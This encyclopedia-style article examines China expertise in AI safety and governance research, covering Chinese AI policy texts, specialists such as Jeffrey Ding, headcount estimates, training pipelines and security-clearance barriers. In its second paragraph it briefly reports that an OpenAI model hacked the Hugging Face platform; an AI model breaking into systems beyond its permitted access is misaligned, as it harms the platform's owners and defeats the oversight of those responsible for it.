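# China expertise in AI safety and AI governance research

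## What China expertise is and how it entered the field

China expertise is the knowledge of Chinese politics, institutions and technology policy that lets a person explain, and sometimes predict, what Chinese officials, companies and scientists do. AI safety and AI governance have both come to rely on it. AI safety is work to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm from people losing control of them. AI governance is the work of studying and making the rules, institutions and agreements that guide how people develop and use AI. The researchers, organisations and funders who do this work (the field, for short) are mostly in the United States and Britain. The United States and China are the two countries building the most advanced systems, so many of the field's arguments include an assumption about what China will do.

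If the US government ordered American companies to stop training their largest models, it is unclear whether Beijing would order Chinese companies to stop too. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a petition for Washington to help "pace" the industry. Euronews, in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026), suggested that Beijing's response might be the more interesting question. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told an audience on 8 September, according to the Center for American Progress in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) writes in *How China Thinks About AI* that he often hears the same reasoning from very intelligent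 people in the AI industry, who tell him that they are not China experts and then defend an American strategy that depends on a claim about China.

A better answer starts with Chinese texts, which do not all agree. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay in favour of slowing AI development. China's Foreign Ministry called it "fearmongering", and the Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper, called it a "Cold War script". On 14 September, the day of the ministry's remark, a Chinese standards body published an updated AI safety framework. As The Straits Times reported in *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*, the drafters worked under the guidance of China's internet regulator and warned of "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI systems that build better AI systems, a danger Amodei had also cited. The framework counts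 against the view of some American commentators, who took the criticism of Amodei's essay to mean that China had rejected cooperation on safety outright.

Weighing the two requires knowing who writes for whom. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang (2026) point out that Amodei's essay also demanded tighter controls on chip exports to China, and that when a foreigner combines a policy proposal with an attack on the Communist Party, the Party will respond to the attack. Looking beyond official outlets, they found that much of China's technology and policy community doubted Amodei's motives or the feasibility of his plan but didn't reject the idea, and that some influential members expressed interest in pacing in conversation. Those conversations are anonymous, so nobody else can check them, and Sheehan and Zhuang stress that the wider community is in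 no way embracing a slowdown. Still, knowing the specific reasons for Chinese scepticism is more useful to a negotiator than being told that China won't slow down.

Specialists did not agree on it either. Kyle Chan, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, complained that AI safety experts too often assume China shares their worries. In *China is scared of AI* (2026), Chan wrote that Chinese companies and policymakers think runaway self-improvement is a long way off and so have little reason to slow down now. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia, told the Guardian that Amodei and the Chinese government had more common ground than people might assume, in a report relayed by the Greek site Enikos in *Κίνα*. The two views are compatible, since officials can write a risk into a framework and still think it remote. Neither addresses the practical half of the question,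 which is what Chinese body could order a company to stop a training run and how it would know that the company had obeyed.

### The parts of expertise

A China specialist can work from Chinese-language sources and has sustained training or experience in Chinese politics, institutions or technology policy. English speakers need about four times as long to learn Chinese as most European languages, according to *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks* by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation in the effective altruism movement (which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good). The organisation also estimates that full-time study brings conversational fluency in 6 to 18 months, but that the formal written Chinese used in plans and regulations takes at least several years.

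The effective altruism movement learned from translating its own terms into Chinese that a translation could be defensible word by word and still have unwanted associations. The first Chinese version of "effective altruism" used a word for altruism that implied a great deal of self-sacrifice, and the whole phrase sounded foreign and rather like a political ideology, which the government might not welcome. One candidate for "existential risk" was very close to the title of a computer game.

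Knowledge of institutions is a separate skill. A foreign reader will not guess from the National Development and Reform Commission's name that Chinese observers have called it the "mini State Council", a nickname Jeffrey Ding explains in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018). Another skill is judging sources, which means knowing whether a text binds anyone, whom its writer wanted to reach, and what else the writer could have published. The simplest checks apply to Western books. The careers guide *Foreign policy analyst* recommends being wary of books about China that have dragon or panda metaphors in the title, and of those that cite no Chinese sources, which are apparently much more common than one would expect.

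Personal contacts provide information that nobody has written down. Americans cannot simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk "very seriously". But according to Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, dialogue often makes it very clear whether the other side has thought seriously about the risk. He adds that such a meeting builds confidence in the other side's understanding, but that judging its intentions requires a separate analysis of its interests.

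Spending time in China helps build all of this expertise. 80,000 Hours recommends living there for at least a year, arguing that people become familiar with Chinese values and customs more by living in the country than through research or a few conversations.

Someone can have several of these parts and still get China wrong. In *Lost in translation*, Stefan Messingschlager, a historian in Hamburg who studies how West Germany acquired its China experts, separates competence (data plus language) from expertise (context plus judgement). In his example, a competent analyst notices that local government debt is rising, while an expert remembers how similar strains disrupted reforms in 1988 and again a decade later, and can judge whether the present case is cyclical or threatens the regime. When Xi Jinping launched his "common prosperity" campaign in 2021, Western headlines announced a Maoist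 turn, although Chinese officials insisted that the policy was neither egalitarianism nor robbery of the rich. The headline writers had the translation but lacked a sense of how much such a slogan commits the Party to.

Messingschlager concludes from this that even governments full of Mandarin speakers need independent scholars. Parts of his case are weak. He does not test his claim that machine translation flattens irony and allusion, and translation software keeps improving. He lists Western misjudgements about Xinjiang, Hong Kong and semiconductors without showing that outside scholars judged them better at the time. The distinction still holds, because someone reading a flawless English translation of a speech must still decide how much weight to give it.

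### Who supplies it

Scholars of Chinese politics are the oldest source of China expertise. During the early Cold War, the Harvard historian John King Fairbank helped Washington understand Mao's China, and the sinologist Wolfgang Franke advised West German policymakers years before the two countries had diplomatic relations. Such scholars bring historical knowledge and do not have to defend a government department's position, but their training does not cover how developers build or test AI models.

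Analysts of Chinese technology policy come closer to that. Sheehan works at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, where his programme combines Chinese-language sources, fieldwork and data. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) covers both the rules and the process of making them. Thompson drew on such analysts for his article, and they disagreed. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics called himself an outlier for thinking that Chinese firms are more serious than most people believe about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work.

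Former officials know what a negotiator can concede and how a ministry handles bad news. Messingschlager's model is Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister, who combined fluent Mandarin with historical training and experience of high office. Government service can also impair judgement. Messingschlager describes ministries where analysts are pressed for quick deliverables, dissent hurts careers, and clearance rules keep analysts from seeing each other's work. Former officials may keep the habits they formed there.

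Researchers inside China have the closest view. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) takes part in expert dialogues with Americans, on topics ranging from loss of control to clarifying terms, according to its *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* But *China-related AI safety and governance*, a later careers review from 80,000 Hours, notes that Chinese think tanks and university departments typically have state backing and may deal directly with particular government departments. These ties give researchers access but also reasons to be careful in public, and foreign readers have to allow for both.

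Chinese researchers abroad have what Messingschlager calls unmatched linguistic ease, but he reports that Beijing's harassment of critics overseas discourages them from speaking. 80,000 Hours says that people with close ties to China also face rising scrutiny in the United States, even in jobs that need no security clearance. These categories overlap a good deal. A scholar may serve in government, and a researcher who left Beijing for Oxford may become a policy analyst there.

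### The party-state in outline

China is a party-state. Communist Party bodies set direction and choose senior personnel, and state bodies turn the Party's decisions into plans, budgets and regulations. Xi Jinping is both general secretary of the Party and president of the state, and his power comes from the Party post. Below the top leadership, six state bodies come up often in discussions of AI.

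- The State Council is the cabinet, under the premier. It issued the national AI plan of July 2017.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the internet regulator, and the lead author and enforcer of binding AI rules.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the economic planning agency. It coordinates AI policy and approves major projects.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology runs national research programmes.
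- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology makes industrial policy for technology companies.
- The Ministry of Foreign Affairs speaks for China abroad.

Chinese government agencies' work on AI overlaps. For example, Ding's 2018 report lists an AI plan for 2016 to 2018 that the NDRC, the CAC and the science and industry ministries issued jointly. Provinces and cities also have their own policies and money to fund them. In an interview for McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*, Ding cited research showing that local and provincial governments account for more than half of China's public spending on science and technology.

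### How the knowledge came in, 2017–2020

Ding's route into the subject shows how small it was. Around 2017 he was studying for a master's degree in international relations at Oxford, where a group on the governance of AI was starting up at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre concerned with the long-term future. The group wanted interns and listed "Chinese language expertise preferred" among the qualifications. Ding was born in Shanghai and moved to Iowa City when he was three. He had kept up his Chinese at a weekend school and then majored in it as an undergraduate. He applied, and the group set him to work on a report about AI in China.

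Ding's report, *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, appeared in March 2018. He drew on his own translations, a compilation of statistics and conversations with people who had consulted with Chinese companies and institutions. He organised the report around four beliefs he considered myths: that Chinese AI planning began with the 2017 plan, that the state directs everything from the top, that China was winning an AI arms race, and that hardly anyone in China discussed AI ethics and safety. He countered the last belief by citing a new book from the research institute of the Chinese technology company Tencent that called for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI, though he also noted that other Chinese AI leaders dismissed such talk.

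To test the arms-race claim, Ding built an index of four drivers of AI development (hardware, data, research and algorithms, and the commercial sector). For each driver, he looked for measures of a country's share of the world total, then combined them into a score from 0 to 100 that represented the country's share of the world's AI capability. China scored 17 and the United States 33. China led only in data, which many people at the time believed would be decisive. Ding calculated that data would have to count more than four times as much as each of the other drivers for China to match the United States. He called the index a first cut, limited to measures for which he could find reliable figures for both countries. Its scores describe only early 2018, and in September 2026 Chan wrote that leading Chinese models were nearly as powerful as Anthropic's and OpenAI's. The index's lasting contribution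 was its method, which turned a confident claim about China into a calculation that other people could redo with different weights.

The newsletter grew out of the same research. Ding had come across a 500-page book on China's AI strategy by Tencent and a think tank under the industry ministry, which few Western analysts had looked at. He translated chapters and emailed them to colleagues, and the emails became a weekly newsletter, ChinAI. Journalists rely on access and established China specialists on background knowledge, but Ding's premise, as he explained in *ChinAI Newsletter*, was that the best-informed people on many AI questions were already publishing in Chinese. Michael Chui, who interviewed him for McKinsey, remarked that many Chinese AI developers read English-language papers and even co-write them, while very few Western practitioners can follow work in Chinese.

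Some of Ding's translations startled people worried about advanced AI. An early issue, *The Bostrom of China?*, translated a long essay on the risks of superintelligence by Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Nick Bostrom, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, had made the same subject famous in English. Ding's April 2019 retrospective, *What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI*, added Zhihua Zhou of Nanjing University, the head of a leading laboratory, who had argued that researchers should stay away from strong AI even if it is possible. These translations disproved the claim that nobody in China thought about these risks, but they could not show that any minister agreed with Zhao or Zhou, or had read them. The selection was also skewed, since Ding mostly translated what he had enjoyed reading that week.

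80,000 Hours had meanwhile noticed the same gap. In February 2018 it published *Improving Sino-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks and other key problems*, a guide by its co-founder Benjamin Todd and by Brian Tse, whom Ding thanked in his report. Todd and Tse (2018) acknowledged that few people in the effective altruism community knew much about China. Todd wrote that his thirteen years of history lessons at school had not included a single module on Chinese history. Organisations working on AI risk were sending people to conferences in China, Todd and Tse wrote, but struggled to find staff who knew about both China and effective altruism.

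The guide, which 80,000 Hours has since revised, calls for only 10 to 20 people with significant expertise within a few years. This estimate was rough, and the suggested division of the first ten people adds up to nine, with four on AI, two on biological risks, two on foreign relations and one on something else. 80,000 Hours also advised against spreading the movement's ideas in China, because early mistakes in wording would be hard to correct and a blacklisting would be nearly irreversible.

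According to the guide, candidates needed connections and trust within the movement as well as knowledge of China, since organisations would find it hard to use the assessments of someone who could not "speak the language of effective altruism". This makes sense, because a scholar of provincial finance who has never thought about loss of control may not see which facts matter. But the condition also favoured young insiders who would learn about China over established scholars who already knew it, and it made disagreement from outside easier to miss. Ding, for example, regularly explained China to the field while still a doctoral student. He was "China lead" of the Oxford programme, spoke at the movement's London conference in 2019 on the strength of more than 70 newsletters (recorded as *Re-deciphering China’s AI dream*), and gave long interviews to 80,000 Hours (*Jeff Ding on China, its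 AI dream, and what we get wrong about both*) and to the Future of Life Institute, another organisation concerned with AI risk (*China’s AI Superpower Dream with Jeffrey Ding*).

A group of translators had already translated the full 2017 plan into English for New America, a Washington think tank, and Ding referred his readers to their version. By the end of 2019, several institutions were producing work on the subject, as the reading list in the *China AI Syllabus* from GovAI, the Oxford group, shows. DigiChina, a joint project of Stanford and New America, had published a collection on the realities of state-led AI development. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University was estimating how much the Chinese government spent on AI research. MacroPolo, the think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, ran a digital project on Chinese AI and published Sheehan's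 work. Ding had testified in June 2019 before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

In the same period, Ding began to rely on outside contributors for ChinAI, paying them from readers' voluntary subscriptions. One of them contributed *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019). The academy, then a year old, drew 1,500 people to its first global summit, including more than 100 leading experts from China and abroad.

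## How many specialists there are and what limits their number

In 2018 Todd and Tse's careers guide called for 10 to 20 people with significant expertise on China. 80,000 Hours estimated that by 2021 around 100 people were working full-time to improve coordination between China and the West on AI safety and governance. This doesn't show that the target was met, because the later figure includes people who work on coordination whether or not they know much about China. Other published estimates are hard to find.

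### The arithmetic behind "around 100"

80,000 Hours guessed that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide worked full-time in AI governance, and that less than 10% of them were actively trying to improve coordination between China and the West. Together these guesses imply fewer than 100 people, but 80,000 Hours wrote "only around 100", treating an upper bound as a central estimate. It also applied the figure to AI safety and governance together, although its calculation left out the few hundred technical safety researchers it had estimated separately.

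Only one part of the estimate comes from a count, which is reported in a footnote. 80,000 Hours looked in October 2021 at the staff of GovAI and of the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and non-profits, and found that three out of 60 people worked on China-related topics. That is 5%, or 50 people in a worldwide field of 1,000. The sample is so small that finding two would have given an estimate of 33, and finding four an estimate of 67. If the 60 had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 14%, or from 10 to 140 people.

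The sample was not random and could be biased in either direction. GovAI grew out of the Oxford group that had recruited Ding partly for his Chinese language skills, so it may have had more staff working on China than most AI governance organisations. But the sample leaves out the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which publishes translations of Chinese AI documents.

The size of the whole field is just as uncertain as the share. Here is how the answer moves when both inputs vary:

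| People working full-time in AI governance | 2% work on China–Western coordination | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| 2,000 | 40 | 100 | 200 |

None of these inputs is absurd, yet the highest result is 20 times the lowest. The estimate therefore supports only a rough conclusion, that there were probably dozens of specialists in 2021 and possibly a little over 100. 80,000 Hours calls its figures rough and the whole review a "shallow investigation". It has since updated the review with events from 2025 and 2026, but the estimate still describes 2021.

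Even if this count were perfect, it would not give the number of China specialists. It would include an event organiser who arranges meetings between American and Chinese scientists, even if she speaks no Chinese. An analyst who reads Chinese procurement notices to help Washington write export controls would be left out because he isn't trying to improve coordination, although he may be the one who can say what a Chinese ministry is likely to do. The count is also a poor guide to the number of researchers in China. The Chinese think tanks and university departments that 80,000 Hours lists as working on AI have thousands of members between them, though most presumably work on other subjects.

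### Where the specialists work

The organisations' own pages give a better idea of who does the work, but they rarely give staff numbers. Concordia AI, founded by Brian Tse, a former investment banker, is unusual in doing much of its work inside China. The event listing *AI Governance in Singapore* lists offices in Beijing and Singapore and describes Tse as an adviser to the World AI Conference, China's largest AI gathering. Effective Altruism's recruitment notice *Researcher, AI x Biosecurity* required the successful candidate to spend at least 70% of the year in the Beijing office.

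Many English-speaking readers follow the Chinese safety debate through Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, which reached its 31st issue in late October 2026. That year's issues covered the US–China AI talks, new Chinese export controls on AI and the updated safety framework from China's standards body. Concordia also published an annual report on the state of AI safety in China. Only two people, Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad, were named on the newsletter's signed items between May and October. Other staff no doubt contributed, so this is not a full count, but it does show how few people relay a large Chinese debate to foreign readers.

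The international strategy team at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, had four full-time members in early 2026, according to its job notice *International Strategy Research Role OR Research Manager*. Only part of the team's work is what IAPS calls "China-watching", meaning reading and summarising Chinese publications for English speakers. The rest is strategic thinking about, for example, whether advanced AI could upset the balance between nuclear powers, and IAPS did not expect people hired for that to be able to do the China work. The team could therefore have had anywhere from one to four China specialists. IAPS planned to hire one or two more researchers, in either line of work.

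GovAI's China specialists are harder to count. Its *Team* page listed about 60 staff in late 2026, and none of their job titles mentions China. Most of the titles give only a rank, such as "research scholar", so some staff may still work on China. The recruitment notice *Head of Community and Partnerships* lists US–China relations among the areas of expertise of GovAI's team and affiliates. Some of that expertise certainly comes from people who are not on staff. Ding, now an assistant professor at George Washington University, sits on the board, and Tse is an affiliate.

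The think tanks that 80,000 Hours recommends to aspiring China analysts include Carnegie, CSET and the Brookings Institution. All three cover far more than AI, so their total staff numbers aren't a useful measure of how many specialists there are. The same is true of the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin, which 80,000 Hours calls Europe's leading think tank on China. The Oxford China Policy Lab has a narrower focus. It describes itself as a hub for China-focused research at Oxford that aims to reduce global risks from US-China competition.

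Adding up the headcounts of these organisations would count some people more than once. Scott Singer is a fellow at Carnegie, co-founded and directs the Oxford China Policy Lab, and is an affiliate of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, according to his Just Security profile. The initiative also lists Kwan Yee Ng, whose main job, according to its profile of Ng, is at Concordia. Tse appears at both Concordia and GovAI, so these three people would be counted as seven.

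A proper census would count people rather than jobs. For each person, it would record whether they can read a Chinese regulation unaided, how long they have lived in China and how recently, and how much of their working week they spend on AI. It would also record which subjects they know, since an expert on Chinese chip factories may not know how the internet regulator drafts rules. It would have to include small outlets such as ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, and projects like DigiChina, whose contributors may have another employer. A second census a few years later would show whether new people are replacing those who leave.

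### Complaints from inside the field

Some people in the field think it has too few China specialists or doesn't listen to them enough. In 2024, *AI Safety Needs To Get Serious About Chinese Political Culture*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticized essays published that year by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, which urged the United States to reach superintelligence before China. The writer feared that Aschenbrenner had drawn a crude analogy between the Chinese Communist Party and the Soviet Union. The writer had the impression that China cares about its security, its territory and its idea of the Chinese people, and has little interest in dominating the world beyond that.

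The post is odd evidence because its writer admitted to being no more of an expert than Aschenbrenner and to having read only summaries of his argument. The writer wanted someone qualified to step in and would have welcomed even undergraduate-level summaries of China's political aims, a modest request of a community that had been discussing China for at least six years.

The replies disagreed about what better knowledge of China would show. One commenter recommended a report in which the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that AI catastrophes are especially likely to start in China because of its record of mishandling crises and censoring news of accidents. The commenter called the report hawkish and said they lacked the expertise to endorse it, but that it had shifted their views. Another, who had spent a decade in China, had very often heard people confidently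 share inaccurate views of the country, and doubted that anyone could read even bestselling books on China critically without something like an undergraduate degree in Chinese studies. A third suspected that the real difficulty was that people outside the top of the Chinese government can see little of how national policy is made. If so, more specialists would help less than the original post assumed.

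These complaints come from a handful of people who chose to comment, so we can't tell how common they are. But the commenters' admissions of ignorance match those Derek Thompson heard from people in the AI industry.

### From language study to a first job

Specialists take years to train, and they spend the first few learning the language. IAPS asks its China-watchers for Mandarin at about level 4 of the HSK, China's official language test for foreigners. Reaching this intermediate level takes much less than the several years of study that 80,000 Hours thinks formal written Chinese requires. IAPS tests whether applicants can read Chinese policy documents, but it expects even strong candidates to have a "somewhat limited understanding" of them without dictionaries or machine translation. It may accept this standard because software makes it good enough, or because too few applicants could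 meet a higher one.

Specialists also need time in China, and this is where the supply has shrunk most. The US-China Education Trust (USCET), a Washington non-profit that promotes educational exchange, set up a working group in autumn 2025 to find out why so few Americans now study there. USCET's *America's China Talent Challenge* (2026) estimates that fewer than 2,000 Americans a year are studying in China, compared with 11,000 in 2019. Most are undergraduates on short programmes. The number of postgraduates, who are more likely to become specialists, has fallen even more steeply. The group believes that if this continues, the United States will face a critical shortage of people with first-hand knowledge of China within a decade, as the current generation retires.

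The working group had access to a wide range of views. David M. Lampton, a veteran scholar of Chinese politics, chaired it, and its members included a former CIA official and a former China coordinator at the State Department. They consulted more than 50 organisations and individuals, from the FBI to China's Ministry of Education, and most of them travelled to Beijing in December 2025. But the US Embassy in Beijing paid for the work, and USCET exists to promote exchanges, so a finding that America needs more of them is unsurprising.

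The forecast of a shortage is also less solid than the enrolment figures. In *The US Is Running Dangerously Low on China Expertise* (Kuo, 2026), USCET's executive director, Rosie Levine, said that the number of Americans studying in China was "in freefall", but also that it had hovered between the mid-hundreds and the low thousands since the pandemic. By that account, a figure of about 2,000 is a low plateau, possibly even a slight recovery. Nobody knows how many of the 11,000 students in 2019 would have become specialists. The loss of future researchers on long stays matters most here, and USCET gives no number for that group.

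Part of the fall is clearly due to lost funding. During the pandemic the US government closed many of the programmes that paid for study in China, including Fulbright and Boren fellowships and the State Department's scholarships for critical languages, and it has not reopened them for mainland China. The USCET report says the Boren awards no longer pay for time there, although 80,000 Hours still cites them as a sign that the US government values it. Since 2023 the Chinese government has run several subsidised schemes for American students, mostly introductory trips of one to three weeks, which USCET expects to have no direct effect on the supply of specialists in the short or medium term. Many of the students who want to stay longer are reluctant to accept Chinese government money.

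They can still apply for scholarships at Peking University's Yenching Academy and Tsinghua University's Schwarzman College, both of which 80,000 Hours recommends. According to the Bush China Foundation's *Kwan Yee Ng* profile, Ng earned a master's degree at Peking University as a Yenching scholar. Her jobs before Concordia included a research fellowship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and a post with Wang Jisi, a Peking University professor of international relations. Kayla Blomquist, the Oxford China Policy Lab's other director, was an American diplomat in China who specialised in emerging technologies and human rights before moving into research, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Kayla Blomquist* profile.

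Taiwan has become the usual alternative for language study. USCET praises the programmes there, but Levine warns that people who only study China from a distance may miss new developments and rely on outdated assessments. Living in Taipei is probably less of a drawback for a translator of published regulations than for a researcher who wants to know whether local officials enforce them.

A newcomer then needs a first job, and most of the openings are short or few. The Oxford China Policy Lab offers a three-month, part-time fellowship open only to Oxford graduate students and affiliated researchers, according to *Fellowship, Oxford China Policy Lab*, a notice on an Effective Altruism website. Most MERICS fellows stay for two to six months, according to MERICS's *Fellowship Program*, and they come from every branch of China studies. Carnegie China has run a fellowship for rising American scholars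 of China since 2020. Its fellows include scholars such as Alexsia Chan, who wrote a book about inequality in China, so it mostly develops the general expertise that AI specialists draw on.

Very little doctoral funding has been specifically for research on both China and AI governance. The Future of Life Institute's *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowship* has gone to five people, three in its 2025 class and two in its 2026 class. In autumn 2026 the institute stopped taking applications for all its fellowships while it reconsidered the programme, and it gave no date for resuming.

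Many people want to work in AI policy generally. IAPS (2025) chose 29 fellows that year from more than 5,600 applicants, or about one in 190. Nobody has published how many of those applicants could read Chinese, so it's hard to tell whether the shortage is of qualified people or of jobs for them. IAPS's modest language requirement suggests that qualified people are scarce. But 80,000 Hours doubts that groups such as GovAI have room for many full-time China staff, and it recommends volunteering or contract work to people who can't get a post there. It also warns translators that a full-time job devoted to AI safety and governance could be hard to find. If the shortage is of jobs, more scholarships will mainly produce specialists for banks, law firms and other parts of government.

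After the first job, a specialist's value depends on continued access to sources and people, which has narrowed but not disappeared. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* reports that on 10 March 2026 researchers from the Safe AI Forum, an American organisation, met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare how the two countries regulate the most advanced models. USCET found that many Chinese scholars are still eager to host Americans. What a visitor can do varies by subject and institution, and the American centers still operating in China told the working group that the best way to find out is to be there and ask known partners.

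### Obstacles in Washington, London and Beijing

In the United States, the most frequently cited obstacle is the security clearance, the vetting that someone must pass to handle classified information. USCET describes a "widespread perception" among students that time in China will keep them from getting a clearance, and says this discourages them from going. Some government agencies told USCET that good candidates with experience of China were harder to recruit because the candidates feared being refused a clearance or waiting longer for one.

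It is unclear how far the belief is justified. 80,000 Hours cites Helen Toner, now CSET's interim executive director, who has suggested that long stays in China or close and continuing contact with Chinese nationals could make it harder to get a security clearance. Unnamed people have also told 80,000 Hours that merely visiting China might rule someone out of some Western government jobs. However, Matthew Pottinger reported from Beijing for Reuters and The Wall Street Journal between 1998 and 2005 and became deputy national security adviser in 2019. His case is weak evidence, especially since 80,000 Hours thinks that working for foreign media does less damage than working for an organisation with ties to the Chinese government. Figures on clearance refusals would settle the matter, but neither 80,000 Hours nor USCET provides any. USCET asks agencies to tell students which kinds of contact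 raise concerns, which would take little effort and would help even if the fear is exaggerated.

The US government has placed trade restrictions on several of the Chinese organisations where an AI safety researcher would most want to gain experience. They include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, whose conferences promote international cooperation on safety, and the developer Z.ai. 80,000 Hours warns that working for such an organisation might later make it harder to get a security clearance or join sensitive American projects.

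People of Chinese origin could fill much of the gap. Chinese enrolment at American universities peaked at 372,000 in 2019 (Simon 2026, *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*), more than 30 times the number of Americans studying in China that year. Many of those students know both countries and need no language training, but security clearance rules restrict them most. Only US citizens can hold an American clearance, and significant ties to China can exclude even citizens. 80,000 Hours reports that the law firm Nixon Peabody noticed a sharp increase in investigations of researchers with Chinese ties in early 2025. 80,000 Hours expects only a small fraction of jobs at the think tanks it recommends to need a clearance, but it still advises Chinese readers to consider the political situation before becoming China analysts in the United States.

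Britain also vets students. Since September 2020, Chinese nationals have had to pass a security check before starting postgraduate study in AI and other subjects with possible military uses. The check covers technical courses, so they can still study Chinese politics freely, but it discourages them from becoming the rarer kind of specialist who understands both how models work and how Beijing governs them.

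American universities have added barriers of their own. After the pandemic, many either never reopened their programmes in China or moved them to Taiwan. USCET found that rules written to protect research in science and engineering now also delay historians and political scientists. Some states have passed laws that severely restrict dealings with China, and public universities in those states have cancelled study trips and banned orders for Chinese books and datasets, which could cut their scholars off from Chinese sources.

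Beijing refuses visas to some scholars because of the nature of their work, and it has imposed a small number of exit bans, which stop a person from leaving the country. Official campaigns against espionage have made some Chinese institutions less willing to host Americans, and censorship has affected the media and official data that foreign analysts rely on. USCET believes these barriers are meant to obstruct politically sensitive research. Incidents involving American students and scholars remain extremely rare, according to USCET, but a few well-known cases are enough to frighten many students, parents and university administrators.

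The best-known measure against an institution came in March 2021, when China sanctioned MERICS, a research institute devoted to China, along with European and British politicians, academics and other institutions. China was responding to sanctions that the European Union, Britain and other governments had imposed on Chinese officials. The Chinese sanctions barred their targets from travelling to China or doing business with it, which is a serious handicap for an institute that studies the country. 80,000 Hours took this as a warning to anyone planning a career in a Western think tank on China.

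Studying abroad for more than six months may also disqualify Chinese citizens from some public posts at home, such as certain police jobs. This leaves fewer officials who know the West, and so fewer people in the Chinese system whom a foreign specialist could easily talk to.

### The case for restrictions, and the risk of doing harm

There are security reasons for the American restrictions. USCET, which wants more students to go to China, acknowledges that Chinese intelligence agents have approached American students there and, in a few documented cases, recruited them. It wants every traveller to be briefed on this before leaving. A student may be an official or work at an AI company ten years later, and one recruited insider could do more damage than dozens of good analysts could make up for. Investigators also can't easily check whom an applicant met during two years in Beijing. Strict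 vetting makes sense from the agency's point of view, because it is blamed when it lets in a spy but not when it turns away an expert.

*America's China Expertise Gap as a Strategic Vulnerability* (2026), a China-US Focus commentary on USCET's findings, accepts that concerns about espionage, stolen intellectual property and political influence are "not unfounded". It argues that treating all contact as suspect leads to "strategic blindness", in which policymakers depend on second-hand analysis and assume the worst. This is plausible, but the commentary gives no example of a decision that went wrong for lack of a specialist, so a reader can't weigh that harm against the harm of a security breach.

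Its largest proposal is a fellowship for 1,000 people a year that combines language training, time in China and a period of public service afterwards. It would cost $150–200 million a year, or $150,000–200,000 per person. If one fellow in 50 went on to work on AI governance, the programme would add 20 specialists a year, a large number compared with the 2021 estimate.

USCET and China-US Focus both propose keeping strict controls on science and engineering while relaxing them for the humanities, social sciences and language study. This would help a historian of the Mao era a great deal but an AI specialist less, because her subject includes both engineering and social science. To learn whether a Chinese company tests its models for dangerous abilities, she has to talk to its engineers, which the controls are meant to prevent.

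More specialists would not necessarily improve outcomes either. 80,000 Hours wants more people to enter the field but expects the typical entrant to have little impact. For the work to matter, advanced AI has to have large effects, coordination has to be possible but not bound to happen anyway, and the specialist has to be in the right place and have good judgement. If each of these four conditions had a 50% chance of holding, independently of the others, all four would hold about 6% of the time. 80,000 Hours still recommends the career because the impact in those cases could be very large.

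80,000 Hours also lists ways that people in this field could do harm. Someone who takes a safety job at a Chinese AI company might improve its practices, or might just help it build powerful systems sooner and worsen the race. Someone who helps governments reach a useful compromise might also make harmful uses of AI easier. Openness about how systems work can help careless or hostile developers. 80,000 Hours warns most strongly against acting alone, because one person's mistake can harm everyone else in the field. It advises newcomers to build a network they can consult and to avoid unilateral action even when they feel sure it is justified.

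## How Chinese documents and statements are read

Most English-speaking readers learn about Chinese AI policy second-hand, through claims such as that Beijing plans to dominate AI by 2030 or that its leaders take AI risk seriously. To make such a claim, someone has to find a Chinese text, work out who issued it and with what authority, translate it, compare it with earlier wording and infer what its writers wanted. A mistake at any step carries over into the claim, and readers who don't know Chinese can't see it.

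### From the Chinese text to the English claim

Speeches by top leaders are the easiest texts to find. On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Communist Party, held a study session on AI. The state news agency Xinhua published its account the next day, and CSET's translation, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), is dated 28 April. Technical documents can take much longer to reach English readers. China published guidelines for writing AI standards in July 2024, and CSET translated them 15 months later. Some texts can't be found at all. In April 2025 China finalised a standard for the data that companies use to train generative AI, but CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training* translates the draft, and CSET had seen no public copy of the final text when the translation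 was published.

The opening lines of an official document usually establish its authority. The State Council's notice on the 2017 AI plan has a State Council serial number, addresses every provincial government, ministry and agency, and tells them to implement the plan conscientiously. These lines show that the plan was an instruction to officials. They also explain why writers give different dates for it. The State Council signed the notice on 8 July, the date that China Justice Observer (2017) gives, and released it on 20 July.

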